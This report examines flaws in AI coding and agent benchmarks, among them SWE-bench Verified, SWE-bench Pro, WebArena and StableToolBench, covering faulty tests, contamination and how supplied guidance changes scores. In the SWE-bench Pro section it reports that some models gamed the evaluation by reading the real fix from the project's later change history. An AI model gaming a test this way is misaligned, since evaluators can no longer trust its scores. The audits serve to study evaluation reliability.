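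To pass the tests for django-14725, a solution must add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway. In its written reasoning, it identified `edit_only` as a parameter added in about Django 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. OpenAI traces this information to Django's release notes, which the model had presumably seen in training. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

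#### A rough ceiling

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be easy to work out:

- 82 ÷ 500 = 16.4% of the tasks are faulty
- 100% − 16.4% = 83.6%, or nearly 84%

The best score at the time, 80.9%, was less than three percentage points below this ceiling, which left little room for better programming to raise the score. The ceiling is only approximate, though, because GPT-5.2 had already passed tasks that should have been out of reach. A score well above 84% would mean that a model had remembered or guessed what the tests required, or that the reviewers had been wrong about some of the tasks.

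The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests can cause such failures. The model o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least one kind of solution. Those tests could still be too lenient, which a study of failures would miss. The 16.4% figure for the whole set is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate. It is already higher than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier.

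*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this selection problem by covering all 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym, a related dataset used to train coding agents. Two AI systems, one built on Claude and one on GPT, looked for tests that were too strict. They could report a fault only after writing a different fix, running it and seeing it fail the tests. They judged the tests too strict in 1,091 tasks (48%) and agreed with each other on 963 of them. The judgment that the different fix was reasonable still came from a language model. Even so, the result suggests that overly strict tests are common wherever a benchmark reuses tests that developers wrote for their own code, and not only among the hardest tasks.

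The same study tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue without revealing the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed the checks, which included one for leaked solutions. It seems hard to tell an agent everything the tests require without also telling it how to write the code.

#### What this means for the claim about supplied information

SWE-bench prompts vary widely in how completely they specify the task. The prompt for the username-validator task is nearly enough on its own, but the one for pylint-4551 is not, because the name `get_annotation` appears in neither the prompt nor the code.

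Passing a task like pylint-4551 depends on knowing what another developer named a function, which even an expert on Pylint could not work out. Such tasks are therefore not evidence that SWE-bench demands expertise. An agent that fails one lacks an arbitrary detail rather than specialist knowledge, and an agent that passes may have remembered the detail. Both results weaken SWE-bench's construct validity because neither shows how much an agent understands about software.

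### Solutions in the issue and in the model's memory

OpenAI's February audit looked at tasks that a model often failed, and mostly found tests that were too strict. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked at successes and found faults that made tasks too easy to pass. They collected 251 patches that SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, had written and that had passed all the tests. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch.

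For 82 of the 251 patches (33%), the solution was already in the issue or in the comments below it. One SymPy issue contains the exact code change. Another 78 patches (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, but the tests were too weak to catch them. In a Django task, for example, the agent's patch passed without the gold patch's error handling or a check for a running event loop. The researchers accepted the other 91 patches as real fixes.

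If only those 91 patches count, the agent's resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. The paper also gives a corrected rate of 5.49%, which matches subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the 286 that the original evaluation marked as resolved. The lower figure is more consistent because the researchers inspected only 251 of those 286.

These percentages cover only the tasks that a fairly weak agent solved. Such an agent is more likely to solve a task that gives away the answer, so the share of leaked solutions in SWE-bench as a whole is probably lower than 33%. The count also includes solutions that appear only in the comments, which Jimenez and colleagues did not use in their experiments. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was almost the same, at 37 of 112 successful patches. OpenAI's reviewers had filtered out issues with too little detail but not those that gave away the solution.

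#### Contamination

A model's training data may include the solution to a task. OpenAI checked three models for this by having GPT-5 question them about each task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the gold patch and 15 turns to draw out details that a model could produce only if it had seen the task before. Another model checked whether GPT-5's questions had given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

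Claude Opus 4.5 repeated word for word a comment that astropy's developers had deleted from their code as part of a fix. Gemini 3 Flash produced the changed lines and their line numbers from only the identifier of the username-validator task. Its regular expression began with `^`, as in the fix that Django adopted, rather than the `\A` suggested in the issue.

OpenAI concludes that the training data of every model it tested included at least some of the tasks and solutions. But its examples are hand-picked, and it doesn't estimate how many tasks the models memorized.

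In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models recall details of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They split each issue into small pieces of information and gave a model a few at a time, starting with the broadest. The model could not see the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, human experts checked whether the model had produced anything specific to the task that it had not yet been told. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

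The lower figure is better evidence of contamination than the 65%, which includes cases where a model named the right file or function. A programmer who knows Django well could often do that from a short bug description. It is hard to tell whether a model remembers the benchmark or knows the library, because the libraries in SWE-bench are among the most widely used in Python.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether this familiarity raises scores. They disguised the tasks without changing what the code does, using four kinds of change: rewording the issue, renaming the project's files, classes and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the lines around the bug. After renaming, Django's `QuerySet` class might appear to the agent as `LedgerSuite`.

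| Model | Original code | Fully disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Most of the drop came from the renaming. Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two percentage points. The agents also took many more actions on the disguised code, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for navigating it. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

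Misleading names could make code harder for anyone to read, so Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 newer tasks, which GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen before its release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 19 is a small number of tasks, and a score that low has less room to fall.

These results suggest that models bring a good deal of their own knowledge to SWE-bench instead of getting all their information from the environment. An agent is meant to find the relevant file by searching the codebase, but it may already know where to look, which makes the tasks easier than the size of the codebase implies. Whether this knowledge is expertise or comes from having seen the answers depends on the task, and a resolve rate cannot distinguish the two.

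OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but still maintains its own version of 484 tasks. Researchers also still use the benchmark to compare models, as the scores in the table show. Without some check for contamination, a score from late 2026 is weak evidence of which models are better programmers.

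### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built it to be harder and less exposed to contamination (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages: 731 tasks are public, 858 are secret, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The public projects have licences that may discourage AI companies from training on their code. The benchmark excludes very small changes, and the average gold patch edits 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in the original SWE-bench.

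They also added to the prompt. Each task has a rewritten problem description and a list of requirements, which people wrote while consulting the tests and the gold patch. Where the tests expect a new function or class, an "interface" section gives its name and location, which would have fixed pylint-4551.

In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source of data for Open Library, a catalogue of books. The description explains why and lists what should work afterwards. The requirements then specify the name of the function that must fetch the data (`stage_from_google_books`), the file it belongs in, the list that must include the new source, and what to do if Google returns several matches for one book. A real customer might well specify how to handle several matches, because that is a decision about how the software should behave, whereas the function's name matters mainly for the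 tests.

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interfaces, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. About two thirds of the successes therefore depended on these additions. Deng and colleagues explain that without them, the tests can reject a good solution because its names are wrong. The additions may also give the agent information it would otherwise have to work out. Both explanations are probably true of some tasks, but the experiment can't separate them because the additions describe the desired behaviour and the arbitrary details together.

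#### Audits of the replacement

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the results of using Claude to analyse 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. Many of the tests, it found, barely checked the required behaviour. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. In another task, the original developers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and their tests require this mistake.

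The post also describes "requirements inflation", where the requirements often go far beyond what an agent needs to pass the tests and describe how the developer wrote the code. This happened because the benchmark's makers were trying to be fair, and it is the clearest case in any of the audits of a benchmark giving agents more information than they need.

In May 2026, Datacurve published an audit alongside DeepSWE, its own competing benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's own site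 gives the SWE-bench Pro figures as 8% and 25%.

Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and 30 tasks is a small sample however many times the models attempt them. A later audit, *Veritas* (2026), found that DeepSWE's official checks can pass incomplete work. It removed one section of the change from each gold patch and ran the checks on what was left. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete patch received full marks. Benchmarks for specialised work can have careless scorers too. *Veritas* describes an evaluator for gene-expression analysis that doesn't penalise an agent for naming the wrong genes, as long as it also names the right ones.

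OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks itself and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, tests that check too little, and misleading descriptions. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

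By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass some of them. Weak tests explain some of these passes because they accept incomplete work, but they are the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. A model that passed all of those tasks and every sound one would score only about 75–77%. The remaining points must come from tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. A "broken" task is therefore not always impossible, and a model may pass it by following the project's conventions, by guessing or from memory.

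SWE-bench Pro also exposed solutions through the projects' change histories, which the earlier audits had not considered. If the agent's copy of a project includes changes made after the point where the task starts, the agent can look up the real fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models did this. Evaluators can prevent it by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific model released in August, changed SWE-bench Pro's official set-up for the same reason before reporting a score on it.

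The benchmark therefore remains in use without OpenAI's support. Its scores from late 2026 depend on whether the evaluator closed this loophole. A lead of a few points means little because roughly three in ten tasks are faulty.

### WebArena Verified

WebArena's answers are less likely to appear as code in a model's training data, but its scoring has similar weaknesses. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, corrected reference answers that didn't match their tasks, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. It also rebuilt the scoring, which had relied on matching text and, for some tasks, on GPT-4's judgement.

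In the new version, an agent has to return its answer in fixed fields. It states whether it was looking something up, changing something or just opening a page, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. A program converts dates, currencies and other common types of data to a standard form before comparing them. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation from ServiceNow, the software company that maintains the benchmark, gives the example of a question about monthly orders, where "Jan" and "January" get the same result. If a task is impossible, the agent has to give a specific reason, such as a missing item or a lack of permission, instead of answering "N/A".

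The scorer also reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the site, which shows what the agent did. This lets it fail some agents that the original scoring could wrongly pass, such as one that opened the right page but never reported the information the user wanted.

The changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent that the team tested. Other agents may gain more or less, because the effect depends on how each agent words its answers. WebArena Verified Hard is a smaller set of difficult tasks. It has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract but 258 according to the documentation for version 2.0.0 of the software, so two scores on "Hard" may refer to different sets.

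In a more recent audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on a 165-task selection from WebArena. Human reviewers then checked every failure under the original scoring against screenshots and records of the site's state, and changed it to a success if the agent had demonstrably done what the user asked. They changed between 9 and 14 results in each configuration, and the best run's success rate rose from 30.91% to 38.18%.

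The errors also distorted a comparison of action limits. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 was credited with 43 successes when it could take 25 actions and 49 when it could take only 15. The corrections raised the totals to 57 and 58, which almost removed the apparent disadvantage of allowing more actions. The reviewers didn't recheck the successes, so their corrections could only raise scores, and false passes may remain.

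Most of the failures were real, however. The best run still failed 102 tasks, and common reasons included scrolling back and forth, answering before finding all the information, and leaving forms unfinished. These look like trouble operating a website, which fits the view that WebArena tests little professional knowledge. The evidence is indirect, because Gan and colleagues classified the agents' behavior rather than their knowledge.

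WebArena has no single figure for how well agents do in late 2026, because the scores come from set-ups too different to rank together. Gan and colleagues used a short version of the benchmark with a tight limit on actions. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent that operates computers, scored some answers by a majority vote of five AI judges and added prompts for each category of site. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) used WebArena Verified but left out 23 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks need could not be downloaded.

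### StableToolBench

ToolBench depended on thousands of live services outside its creators' control, and many soon stopped working. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) retested these services and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the rest returned errors, and some required permission that the researchers didn't have. When they repeated some of the original experiments, every method they tried had a lower pass rate than Qin and colleagues had reported.

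The judge was also unreliable. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests three times with a single path of steps and three times with the depth-first search. The average pass rate was 34% with the single path and 51% with the search. But the judge labeled almost the same number of requests as solved, about 18 with the single path and 20 with the search. It labeled about 31 requests as unsolvable with the single path and 60 with the search, even though the requests were identical. According to Guo and colleagues, an answer to an unsolvable request passes automatically. Much of the search's apparent advantage in these runs therefore came from the judge labeling the same requests inconsistently.

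StableToolBench addresses both problems. To deal with the missing services, Guo and colleagues saved about 165,000 responses from earlier calls. When an agent makes a call, the system looks for a saved response, then tries the real service. If both fail, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the interface's documentation and up to five real examples. The system saves each new response, so later agents that make the same call get the same answer.

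To make the scoring more consistent, StableToolBench used three language models to decide in advance which requests were solvable, and kept 765 of the 1,100 in the test. The solvable pass rate is the score on these requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Agents can therefore no longer pass a request just because the judge has declared it impossible. The paper's text gives one point for a solved request, half a point for an unsolved one and nothing for an uncertain one, but the last two scores are probably swapped by mistake.

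The search still helped under the new scoring, raising ChatGPT from 46.6% to 63.0%, so the original finding holds even though the original judge was poor evidence for it. The ranking of the models changed, however. At launch, GPT-4 ranked first, and ToolLLaMA with the search scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. In StableToolBench, GPT-4 scored 58.5% and a later version of ToolLLaMA scored only 46.6%.

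The original scoring could not catch a wrong number from a real service. With simulated responses, if the service is no longer available, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a plausible number, and an agent that reports it accurately can pass even though the number isn't based on real data.

The scores in the StableToolBench paper date from May 2024 and cover models only up to GPT-4 Turbo. They show what the repairs changed, but not how well an agent from late 2026 would do.

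## Experiments that change what the agent is told

Removing the added requirements from SWE-bench Pro cut GPT-5's score by two thirds, which shows how much a score can depend on what the agent is told. Such comparisons are difficult to interpret because it is hard to change just one thing. Extra files make a prompt longer as well as more informative, a list of tools provides a hint about the type of task, and expert advice can include details that matter only for scoring.

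### Comparisons in the founding papers

The papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolLLM each compare results when the agent is told different things. Their scores are out of date, since nearly all the models are from 2023, but newer studies are difficult to interpret for the same reasons.

#### SWE-bench: the right files, and less to read

Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks when BM25, a search program, picked the files for its prompt. BM25 ranks files by the words they share with the issue. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), it found every file that the gold patch edits in about 40% of tasks, and none of them in almost half. Jimenez and colleagues therefore tried an oracle setting, in which the model received only the files that the gold patch edits. They then trimmed these files to the edited lines, plus 15 lines on either side.

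| What Claude 2 received with the issue | Resolve rate | Approximate number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Files picked by the search program | 1.96% | 45 |
| The files that the gold patch edits | 4.8% | 110 |
| Only the edited regions of those files | 5.93% | 136 |

Supplying the oracle files more than doubled the score, but this both added the right code to the prompt and removed irrelevant code. The search results suggest that irrelevant code does harm by itself. When the limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the average share of the needed files in the prompt rose from 30% to 51%, yet Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, apparently because so much irrelevant code was added too.

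Trimming keeps the same files, but it both shortens the input and shows the model where in each file to make the change. The length of the input and the location of the code both seem to matter, and these experiments don't separate their effects on the gain.

The overall score tripled partly because the scorer could apply more of Claude 2's patches, which may have little to do with understanding the problem. The scorer could apply 43% of the patches when the model had the search results and 68% when it had the trimmed files. Among the patches the scorer could apply, the share that resolved the task also rose, from 4.6% to 8.7%.

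Claude 2 failed about 94% of the tasks even when it was shown the exact region to edit. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, resolved 3.79% with the search results and 9.39% with the trimmed files. Knowing where to look helped a lot relative to such low scores, but it wasn't the main thing these models lacked. The remaining failures don't prove a lack of specialist knowledge either, because the edited files don't always contain all the code needed to understand a bug, and the models had to write a patch without running anything.

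#### WebArena: a hint about impossible tasks

The original WebArena prompt told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks, so Zhou and colleagues removed it and ran the tasks again. Their published rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible.

| Model | Hint in the prompt | Possible tasks solved (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Success rate |
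|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

Without the hint, GPT-4 solved 34 more possible tasks and recognised 12 fewer impossible ones, a net gain of 22. GPT-3.5 solved no more possible tasks and lost 18 of its 21 successes on impossible ones, where it tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

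Whether the hint helps GPT-4 depends on how many impossible tasks the benchmark contains. The hint cost GPT-4 4.39 percentage points on the possible tasks and gained it 33.34 points on the impossible ones. If *x* is the share of impossible tasks, the two effects cancel out when:

4.39(1 − *x*) = 33.34*x*, so *x* ≈ 0.12

Only about 4% of WebArena's tasks are impossible, so the hint lowered GPT-4's score. The same hint would have raised the score on a benchmark with more than about 12% impossible tasks.

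The hint contains no facts about the websites and only made GPT-4 more likely to give up, yet removing it raised the success rate by nearly a quarter. This is a problem for any experiment that adds guidance to a prompt, because the guidance may change how an agent behaves without giving it any knowledge it lacked.

#### ToolLLM: supplied interfaces and found ones

ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of the test requests when it received the oracle interfaces, and 67.3% when it received five interfaces that a search model had picked from the full collection. Qin and colleagues explain that the oracle interfaces gave no advantage because many of them have close substitutes, some of which work better, and the search model finds those substitutes.

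The scoring rules allow a less favorable explanation. If none of the supplied interfaces is relevant, the judge treats the request as unsolvable and passes a refusal. An agent given the oracle interfaces usually has to complete the request to pass. If the search model returned five irrelevant interfaces for the same request, the agent could give up and still pass, so worse search results could raise the score.

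There is some evidence against this. The win rate, which reflects answer quality, also rose, from 60.0% to 63.1%, but it isn't an independent check because it builds on the same pass verdicts. The search model's score is better evidence. It was 84.9 out of 100 on a measure that rewards placing relevant interfaces near the top of the list, so the model probably returned five useless interfaces only rarely.

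The average also combines gains and losses. With the search model, the pass rate rose by 7 points on new requests for single tools that ToolLLaMA had trained on, but fell by 8.5 points on requests that combine several tools from an unfamiliar category. The number of interfaces supplied may partly explain this. An oracle set for a request with several tools can hold up to 15 interfaces. The search model always supplies five, so the agent has fewer to choose from but may lack one it needs.

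The same paper also reports a test on APIBench, a separate dataset, with a much stricter scorer. The model has to call the right interface from one of three large collections of machine-learning models, and a program compares the structure of the call with a reference.

| Collection | ToolLLaMA with its own search model | ToolLLaMA with the oracle interface |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 16.8% | 88.8% |
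| TorchHub | 51.2% | 85.9% |
| TensorHub | 40.6% | 88.6% |

Here the oracle interface raised scores by 35 to 72 points. These figures probably exaggerate its value, since the search model had not trained on APIBench and the scorer gives no credit for a substitute that would have worked. But they make it hard to conclude from ToolBench that agents don't need supplied tools. A better test would first determine which requests are solvable, as StableToolBench does, and then compare oracle interfaces with those found by search.

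### Familiar tasks with every domain's tools

The tools a benchmark provides can reveal what kind of task the agent faces. An agent that has only a code editor and a terminal can guess that it is supposed to write code. General AgentBench removes this clue by giving the agent the tools of seven benchmarks at once. Li and colleagues tested ten models on 496 tasks from those benchmarks, including 50 from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted every task three times with all the tools and three times with only the tools of the task's own benchmark.

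All ten models did worse on average with the full set of tools. The relative drop ranged from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows four of the models and lists the score for the limited set of tools first. WebVoyager is a test of finding information on websites.

| Model | Average of all benchmarks | SWE-bench Verified tasks | WebVoyager tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
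| GPT-5 | 60.9% → 47.1% | 40.0% → 36.0% | 76.4% → 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% → 45.0% | 55.0% → 54.0% | 45.0% → 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% → 32.4% | 26.0% → 26.0% | 49.0% → 46.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.9% → 29.7% | 20.0% → 14.0% | 29.2% → 43.1% |

Scores fell somewhat less on the SWE-bench tasks than on the rest. Nine of the ten models did worse and one stayed level, with an average relative drop of about 14%, against 19% for all the benchmarks together. One likely reason is that a bug report already makes it clear that the job is to change code, so the choice of tools adds little. However, the sample has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points.

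The rises on WebVoyager show the main confound, which is that adding tools gives the agent new abilities as well as making the right tool harder to identify. In one search task, an agent with only a web search needed six rounds to find a particular sentiment-analysis model and learned little about it. With the full set of tools, the agent queried a catalogue of such models directly and got a complete description. The fall in the average score therefore reflects both the difficulty of choosing among more tools and the benefit of having them. The extra tool descriptions also lengthen the prompt, and longer prompts had lowered Claude 2's performance on SWE-bench.

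General AgentBench contains no tasks from WebArena or ToolBench, and the models tested on it all date from 2025. It still supports part of the critics' second claim, since conventional benchmarks help an agent by limiting it to relevant tools. But that helps the agent choose a tool, and an engineer or a chemist would need this help as much as a novice would.

### Expert guidance in eight fields

The critics' claim is mainly about specialist knowledge, and a direct way to test it is to give the agent that knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with "skills", which are folders of instructions that a scaffold makes available to an agent. A skill describes how to do a class of tasks, and may include scripts, templates or worked examples.

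The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields. Of these, 81 are estimated to take a human specialist more than an hour without AI. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each combining a model with a scaffold. Every configuration attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without. A fixed program scored all 9,396 runs.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

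| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
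| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

#### Software against the other fields

Scores on software tasks rose 11.6 points, while scores on the other 71 tasks rose an average of 17.7. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, which contains a great deal of software but less of the procedures that other specialists use. This fits the critics' view that programming knowledge is now so common in models that a software benchmark barely tests for it.

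The natural-science tasks are the best evidence for this explanation. They started from a higher pass rate than the software tasks and still gained more than twice as much, so software's smaller gain isn't just due to having less room to improve. But natural science also accounts for much of the difference between software and the other fields. Without it, the average gain outside software drops to about 15 points. Finance gained only slightly more than software, and closed slightly less of the gap between its starting score and 100% than software did. Each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so changing a few of them could change the order of the fields in the table.

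An 11.6-point gain is substantial. Even in software, the agents lacked useful procedures or failed to apply them without a reminder. None of these tasks comes from SWE-bench, so the result doesn't show how much a skill would help there.

#### How much of the gain is expertise

To keep answers out of the skills, the researchers required contributors to write them from general experience or take them from public collections. Automatic checks rejected any skill that contained a task's expected output or the exact commands of its solution. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find the relevant one itself.

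The researchers' selection of tasks, however, probably inflated the average gain of 16.6 points. They rejected tasks on which expert guidance made no measurable difference, so the gain describes tasks chosen partly because guidance affects them, not professional work in general.

The gain is also very uneven. The ten tasks that benefited most gained an average of 67 points and account for nearly half of the total improvement across the benchmark. The other 77 tasks gained an average of about 10 points. Among the ten, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4% on a task that involves replaying the use of a language model's cache, and from zero to 81.5% on one that involves detecting network intrusions.

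The SkillsBench researchers found that the skills for these ten tasks contained ready-made scripts, the right data sources, procedures for the problem at hand, and file-format rules that the scoring program checks. They recommend that skill writers concentrate on such details when an agent can't infer them. A format rule may be a real convention of a field or just a requirement of the tests, like the function name in SWE-bench's pylint task. The overall gain doesn't show how much comes from each kind of rule.

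It also doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having more text. The researchers didn't test agents with irrelevant or general text of the same length, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the added context. But more text isn't always better. Short and medium-length skills raised scores by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most exhaustive ones raised them by only 0.7.

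The scaffold also affected the gain. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42–43% of the tasks in both scaffolds tested. With the same skills, it gained 18.2 percentage points in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source one. This difference suggests that the gain depends on more than what the model didn't know.

#### Harm, and guidance that agents write themselves

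The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by default. Others pointed the agent to a solver it couldn't debug.

The measured harm was small. The largest drop, 7.4 points, occurred on two tasks, scheduling exams and detecting stolen data in network traffic. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the drop amounts to four runs, which could easily be chance. The researchers' reading of individual runs is better evidence that harm occurs than these averages.

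In a further test, agents in three of the configurations first wrote their own skills and then used only those. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas the expert-curated skills raised the same configurations by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the skills the agents wrote were confidently wrong, but the agents also failed to find some of their own skills, and writing them took effort away from the task. The comparison doesn't separate these problems, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models lacking the experts' knowledge.

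Figures from an earlier version of the benchmark still circulate. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites the February 2026 version, in which curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by 1.3. The gain from curated skills has hardly changed since, but the loss from self-written ones is now several times larger. The strongest model in the current version is GPT-5.5, so neither version measures how much the GPT-6 generation would gain from the same guidance.

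### Guidance for telecom operations

A similarly named study, *SKILLS*, tests guidance in a single industry, telecom. Its 37 scenarios involve the industry's standard interfaces for orders, customer records, network faults and so on. In both conditions, the agent can call these interfaces on simulated servers. In one condition, it also receives a document with the workflow steps, business rules and required formats.

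The document raised the pass rate by 5.4 to 18.9 percentage points, or two to seven scenarios, across seven model configurations. The effect was largest on the nine "complex" scenarios, where the five configurations with published results improved by 33 to 44 points, or three or four scenarios each. On the four easy scenarios, only one of the five improved, and one got worse.

The author designed the complex scenarios so that a capable general model should fail without the document, because the rules it needs appear nowhere else. Large gains from providing the document are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show how often real telecom work depends on such rules.

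One of the rules is that the code for a 15-minute measuring interval is `g_15mn`, which someone who works with these interfaces might know. Another, used to rank problems, gives Platinum customers a weight of 10, Gold customers 7 and Silver customers 4. An experienced telecom engineer from another company could not know those weights. Both rules help the agent, but the weights are a company's private information, not specialist knowledge in the critics' sense.

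Nemotron 120B provides a rough check on the effect of general advice. It ran once with its normal settings and once with a short extra instruction to call tools directly, use exact values and avoid repeated checks. The instruction contains no telecom rules, yet it raised the pass rate without the document from 59.5% to 67.6%. With the document, both versions reached 78.4%. So perhaps two fifths of the document's apparent benefit for the normal version could have come from generic advice about using tools. In the network layout scenarios, the normal version used most of its tool calls to set up places to run code and only about 3% for the telecom work itself.

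The document also lowered some scores. Two models scored 25 points lower with it on the network-layout scenarios, though that group has only four scenarios, so the drop is one failure per model. Reasoning models sometimes overrode the document, for example by replacing the industry's code for a time interval with the international standard format, which the interface doesn't accept.

*SKILLS* is weaker evidence than SkillsBench. Each scenario ran only once per condition, and the author revised the documents after seeing results on the same scenarios, so the documents may work better on those scenarios than on new tasks. The published results for the model GLM-5 Turbo are also inconsistent. The results by difficulty add up to 31 passes with the document, but the overall pass rate implies 29. That difference of two scenarios equals the model's entire overall gain.

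### Robots with and without privileged information

The information an agent is given also makes a large difference in simulated robotics. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks such as assembling furniture, catching a ball and putting groceries away. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 77% of 391 tasks in the "Privileged" setting and 30% of the same tasks in the "Standard" setting. The abstract gives 34% for the Standard setting because that figure covers a larger set of 456 tasks.

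In the Standard setting, the agent receives what a real robot would, mainly camera images and joint readings. It usually gets one continuous attempt, although the simulation pauses while it computes. In the Privileged setting, it can read the exact state of every object and restart the simulation any number of times before submitting a finished movement plan.

The 47-point difference therefore reflects more than the value of information. To break it down, the researchers added features of the Privileged setting to the Standard one and reran GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks.

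| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard setting, repeated | 28% |
| Standard, plus the exact state of objects | 45% |
| Standard, plus unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Standard, plus both | 68% |
| Full Privileged setting | 77% |

Exact information about the objects added 17 points, and restarts added 25. Restarts let the agent try a movement, see what happens and try again, although they give it no information directly. They also let it save its progress, so it doesn't have to repeat the parts it has already got right. In the runs with restarts, 66% of the successes came in an attempt that began from a saved state.

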